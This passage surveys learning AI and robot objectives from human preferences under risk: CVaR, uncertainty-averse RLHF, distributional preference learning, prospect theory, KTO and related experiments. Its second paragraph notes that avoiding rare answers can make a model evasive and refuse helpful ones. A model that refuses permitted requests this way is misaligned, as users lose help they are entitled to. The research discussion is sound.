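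This *pessimism* applies only to the utility function. Once that is fixed, the learner still maximises mean utility, so it would choose bold if the comparisons determined that the utilities of steady and bold had their earlier values. The learned policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the recorded data cover well.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, with about one and eight billion parameters, on 10,000 comparisons that prioritised safety. GPT-4o then compared the answers to 280 test prompts in 14 categories of harm. Xu and colleagues report that UA-PbRL reduced harmful answers compared with ordinary RLHF. They explain that harmful sentences are rare in the data, so the method assigns them high uncertainty and avoids them. But some helpful answers are also rare, so a method that avoids rare answers can become evasive.

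### Judges who disagree

Fitting a single utility can also hide disagreement between judges. Suppose half the judges of a chatbot look for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. One answer gives dangerous instructions, and the other refuses and offers safer advice. The helpfulness judges give these answers utilities of 3 and 1, and the harmlessness judges give them −9 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the helpfulness judges prefer the instructions 88 per cent of the time and the harmlessness judges almost never do, so the instructions win 44 per cent of all comparisons. The single utility that fits this result puts the instructions only 0.24 below the refusal, whereas averaging the two groups' utilities puts them 4 below. By the formula for the best RLHF policy, with β at 1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, a model trained on the fitted utility would give the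 instructions 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for one trained on the average utilities.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data, such as who the judge was or what the instructions asked for. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they win against all the others. Like any win rate, the Borda count largely ignores how much a losing group minds. Gölz and colleagues later measured how much average utility pooling answers in this way can lose.

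Distributional preference learning fits a distribution of utilities to each response instead of one number. This is possible even without a record of who the judges were, because each response is compared with many others. A response that everyone finds mediocre nearly always beats bad responses and loses to good ones. A response that divides the judges wins about half its comparisons with either kind. A model that fits a spread of utilities can distinguish these two responses, while a model that fits a single number gives them the same utility.

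A cautious developer can then rank responses by a low quantile of the distribution. In the example, the instructions have a utility of 3 or −9 and the refusal always has 1, so any quantile below the median favours the refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's dialogue data, which mix comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Ranking by a low quantile made the learned scores less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

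The method suits data from judges with different aims. When Xu and colleagues included it in their language-model test, it improved safety but did worse than UA-PbRL. They suggest this was because the comparisons all put safety first, so there was little disagreement to find. A low quantile protects whichever group dislikes a response, whether or not its objection is reasonable. If a few judges strongly dislike any mention of vaccines, the method will steer the model away from accurate medical advice about vaccines.

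### What the average loses, and who sets the risk level

UA-PbRL's robot experiments give the clearest measurement of how much mean performance falls when training guards against bad outcomes, because one comparison changes only the objective. For the Ant, maximising CVaR instead of the mean improved the worst tenth of episodes by 16 per cent and made the mean worse by 7 per cent. For the Swimmer, the worst tenth improved by 14 per cent and the mean worsened by 13 per cent.

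In the language-model experiments, mean utility fell much less or not at all. This makes sense because a language model that always gave its highest-rated response would maximise both the mean and CVaR at every level. The two objectives conflict only because the divergence penalty keeps responses varied, or because a small model can't improve on one kind of prompt without getting worse on another. A robot can't remove the noise from rough ground, so it has to take a longer route to be safe. A language model faces a similar problem when judges disagree, because it can't choose who reads its response.

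None of these experiments derived the risk level from the people whose preferences the model was supposed to follow. Chaudhary and colleagues compared several levels and reported how reward and perplexity changed. RePULSe has no risk level, but its developers must choose how heavily to weight the search for bad responses. In distributional preference learning, someone must choose a quantile.

Liu and colleagues let the user choose α within limits that the developer sets, and warn that someone could deliberately raise it to make a model less careful. They found no generally accepted way to choose α in any field that uses CVaR. Energy companies often use values between 0.1 and 0.01, and other users follow regulations or try several values. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating α from people's behaviour instead, as Gagne and Dayan did in 2021 by fitting a CVaR model to sequences of risky choices.

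## 2020–2026: asking people about gambles

To estimate a person's attitude to risk, a learner needs data on choices between gambles and a model of how people make those choices. Expected utility is often a poor model of them.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives a classic example from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a guaranteed \$1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of \$5 million, an 89 per cent chance of \$1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most people also prefer a 10 per cent chance of \$5 million to an 11 per cent chance of \$1 million. Both choices offer the same exchange, which is to give up an 11 per cent chance of \$1 million for a 10 per cent chance of \$5 million. Someone who maximised expected utility would accept it both times or neither time, whatever their utilities were.

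### Cumulative prospect theory

The best-known alternative is *cumulative prospect theory*, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, built to describe such choices. It changes expected utility in two ways. First, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now, and losses count for more. The value of a change $x$ is

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

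The numbers are medians from an experiment with 25 graduate students. The factor of 2.25 represents *loss aversion*, and the exponent makes each further dollar matter slightly less, whether won or lost.

Second, people replace probabilities with decision weights. For losses, the weighting function is

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\delta}}{\big(p^{\delta}+(1-p)^{\delta}\big)^{1/\delta}},\qquad \delta=0.69$$

and gains have the same formula with 0.61 in place of 0.69. The function inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. It applies to cumulative probabilities, so the weight of a loss is $w$ of the chance of doing at least that badly, minus $w$ of the chance of doing worse.

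Suppose a robot's shortcut causes a collision 1 per cent of the time and makes a pedestrian step aside 49 per cent of the time. The collision is the worst outcome, so its weight is $w(0.01)=0.04$, four times its probability. The weight for the pedestrian stepping aside is $w(0.50)-w(0.01)=0.45-0.04=0.41$, which is less than its probability of 0.49.

Tversky and Kahneman's subjects chose repeatedly between a gamble and various guaranteed amounts of money, which showed what each gamble was worth to them. The table gives the median of these values for gambles over \$100.

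| Gamble | 5 per cent chance | 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Win \$100 | worth \$14 | worth \$78 |
| Lose \$100 | as bad as losing \$8 | as bad as losing \$84 |

The subjects overpaid both to get a small chance of winning and to avoid a small chance of losing. When the probability was high, they were cautious about gains and took risks to avoid losses. Of the 25 subjects, 22 showed all four tendencies. A single CVaR level cannot reproduce this pattern, because a gamble's CVaR at any level below 1 is never above its mean.

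### Robots that expect people to be cautious

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) used the theory to help robots predict people's choices. They compared it with a "noisily rational" model, in which people usually choose the action with the highest expected reward but sometimes make mistakes. Like Bradley–Terry, this model gives the better action a higher probability, so it can never predict that most people will choose the worse one.

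In the first study, 30 people recruited online imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a \$500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a fee. The researchers varied the chance of a red light (5 or 95 per cent), how they described that chance, and whether people had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide.

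Most people stopped in every condition, even when the chance of a red light was 5 per cent and accelerating had the higher expected reward. Prospect theory can explain this. With the median parameters, a 5 per cent risk of losing \$500 is as bad as a certain loss of about \$41, although it costs only \$25 on average, so a typical person would stop if the late fee were \$35. The prospect-theory model predicted people's choices much better at the 5 per cent risk and about equally well at 95 per cent.

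In the second study, a person and a robot arm stacked cups. A stable tower earned 20 points, and an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so its mean was 21. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower. The prospect-theory model again fitted their choices far better, but this is weak evidence for the theory. The researchers scored each model on the choices they had fitted it to, and the noisily rational model could at best predict an even split. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, prospect theory would value the unstable tower at about 23 certain points and predict the opposite choice. Ordinary risk aversion, with a concave utility function, would explain the preference for the stable tower just as well.

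Ten people then built towers with the real robot. They chose the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The noisily rational robot predicted that they would choose the unstable one, so it often reached for the cup that the person wanted. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished faster, the arm travelled less, and people rated the work as more efficient. Their preference for this robot fell just short of statistical significance.

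Kwon and colleagues note that the robot must know the rewards and probabilities that people face. The robot also predicts people's caution only to stay out of their way, whereas a robot that acts on someone's behalf has to decide whether to be cautious itself.

### Kahneman–Tversky optimisation

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, brought prospect theory to language models with a method called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. Its data are single responses that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. Let $r$ be the logarithm of the response's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. The method maximises the average of

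$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if the response is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

where σ is the logistic function and the reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the model's divergence from the reference model. Making a desirable response more likely raises $v$, but by less and less. The factor β sets how quickly this levelling off happens.

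| Part of prospect theory | In Kahneman–Tversky optimisation |
|---|---|
| Reference point | kept |
| Diminishing sensitivity to gains and losses | kept, with a logistic curve instead of a power |
| Loss aversion | adjustable through $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, but off by default |
| Weighting of probabilities | left out |

Ethayarajh and colleagues left out the weighting function because people don't see the full distribution of a model's responses. They replaced the power curve because it made training numerically unstable. For most tasks, they recommend giving desirable examples at least as much total weight as undesirable ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest the reverse for tasks such as preventing toxic text.

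The method works well for training. It matched or beat direct preference optimisation on models of one to 30 billion parameters, and still did so in one test after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the desirable examples. On a school mathematics test, one model scored 53.5 per cent when trained with the method and 40 per cent when trained with direct preference optimisation. *MR-Align* (2025), which trains models to be factual, builds on the method and credits it with handling unbalanced labels well.

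But these results are weak evidence about attitudes to risk. The "gains" and "losses" are changes in a response's probability, so a model can be "risk-averse" in this sense without avoiding rare harmful responses. In one test, replacing the curve with a straight line, which the researchers call risk-neutral, cut the score on a set of reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 6.1. A likely reason is that a straight line rewards the model without limit for making undesirable responses less likely. Nobody asked people about gambles, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say people almost certainly judge text differently from money.

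Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restore the weighting function in *Humanline*. They assume that people distort the probabilities of text as they do the probabilities in gambles for money. During training, they ignore some words so that the rest roughly follow the distorted distribution. At instruction following, models trained this way on fixed data matched models trained on their own fresh responses. The weighting still applies to changes in the probability of words, and its shape comes from the experiments with money.

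### Learning from comparisons of risky actions

Tung and colleagues came closer to the original problem in July 2026 by having a judge compare actions with uncertain outcomes. Their simulated robot moves among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. It can take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene, the program simulates 50 rollouts, in which the pedestrians may react differently, so each action is a lottery over 50 outcomes. Each rollout produces five numbers: the smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far the robot made pedestrians deviate, its progress towards the goal, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions.

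The judges are programs that compute an outcome's value as a weighted sum of the five numbers. One kind averages these values, as in expected utility theory. The other applies prospect theory, with either Tversky and Kahneman's parameters or stronger ones, including a loss aversion of 3. Both kinds choose between actions according to the Bradley–Terry model.

Two learners then estimate the judge's values. The expected-utility learner fits only the five weights, while the prospect-theory learner also fits the parameters for risk. A learner's regret is the value lost, by the judge's standard, when it chooses the action in new scenes. The expected-utility learner had lower regret with the expected-utility judge, and the prospect-theory learner had lower regret with both kinds of prospect-theory judge. With those judges, the prospect-theory learner's regret kept falling as comparisons were added,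 while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher.

The mismatched learner can fit the judge's caution only by adjusting its weights. Suppose an action leads to a collision in one rollout out of 50. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameter for losses, the judge treats this 2 per cent chance as if it were about 8 per cent. An expected-utility learner can match that by making collisions nearly four times as bad. But if another action leads to a collision half the time, the judge treats that chance as only 46 per cent, so the learner's inflated penalty is far too large.

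Tung and colleagues call the results preliminary. They come from five random seeds and no human subjects, and, as one would expect, each learner did best when the judge behaved as the learner assumed. The simulation is also a poor test of very rare accidents. A collision that happens once in 1,000 attempts would appear in only about 5 per cent of sets of 50 rollouts, and would then look like a 2 per cent risk. The weighting formula uses Tversky and Kahneman's parameters but differs from their formula, which would give the 2 per cent chance a weight of about 6 per cent instead of 8.

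### Whether to copy the judge

Measuring regret by the judge's own standard assumes that the robot should share the judge's attitude to risk, which is open to dispute. If people overweight rare disasters by mistake, a robot that shares their attitude will repeat the mistake. But the extra weight may instead express how much they care about avoiding disaster, in which case a robot that removes it overrides their preferences.

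Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two roles for an AI agent. As a *proxy*, it represents its user and should replicate the user's attitude to risk. As an *off-the-shelf tool*, it should achieve good outcomes, and its developers should set or tightly limit its attitude to risk. On the proxy view, the agent should maximise the prospect-theory value, an objective that *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) applies to tasks with many steps. Someone who thinks the distortions are mistakes would use the same model to estimate and remove them, then maximise mean utility under the true probabilities.

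A designer can take a position in between by removing one part of the theory and keeping another. Suppose the outcomes of the earlier steady and bold policies are dollars gained or lost by a person with the median parameters.

| What the machine maximises | Steady | Bold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prospect-theory value | 4.12 | 2.37 | steady |
| Same values, true probabilities | 4.12 | 4.06 | steady, narrowly |
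| Same, without loss aversion | 4.12 | 4.58 | bold |
| Mean in dollars | 5 | 5.8 | bold |

So the designer must decide whether loss aversion is a mistake, as well as whether people weigh probabilities wrongly. In this example, the decision about loss aversion determines the choice.

Tversky and Kahneman offered their theory as "a descriptive, not a normative, theory", so it doesn't settle the matter. Some evidence suggests that the distortions are mistakes. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value guaranteed payments described in pieces, like lotteries. For example, a 10 per cent chance of \$25 became 10 per cent of \$25 for sure. People misvalued these payments in the same ways as lotteries, often just as strongly. Those who misvalued them most also showed the strongest distortions with real lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of the distortion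 comes from the difficulty of the calculation.

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* argues that the finding depends on the 75 per cent of subjects who made errors on the comprehension questions and gave unusually noisy answers. However, the link between the two kinds of task is about as strong among subjects who made no errors in training. Neither side doubts that people's choices show the patterns. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, dozens of studies, possibly hundreds, have replicated them.

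People may stand by a mistaken attitude to risk even after the odds are explained to them, so copying only the attitudes they stand by may still copy mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people can spend a lifetime in a competitive environment without learning to weigh probabilities correctly. Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that it can be hard to tell an attitude to risk from a simple error about probability.

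The answers are also unreliable. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated some gambles on another day, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that different ways of asking give inconsistent results, and that hypothetical choices don't predict real ones.

The wording can even reverse a choice. Tversky and Kahneman's median subject would find a certain \$100 as good as a 71 per cent chance of \$200, and so would prefer the certain \$100 to a 68 per cent chance. Suppose a researcher instead gives the same person \$200, then offers a choice between losing \$100 for certain and a 32 per cent chance of losing all \$200. The final amounts and probabilities are the same, but this person finds a certain loss of \$100 as bad as a 64 per cent chance of losing \$200, so they now take the gamble. A machine that copied both answers would choose differently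 depending on how someone described the task.

People's answers are least helpful for the rarest disasters. Tversky and Kahneman found that their formula fits reasonably well for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent, but said that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. For a collision that happens once in 10,000 trips, the formula gives a weight about 17 times the true probability, while a person who ignores the risk gives it no weight. A robot that copied this person would take no care to avoid the collision.
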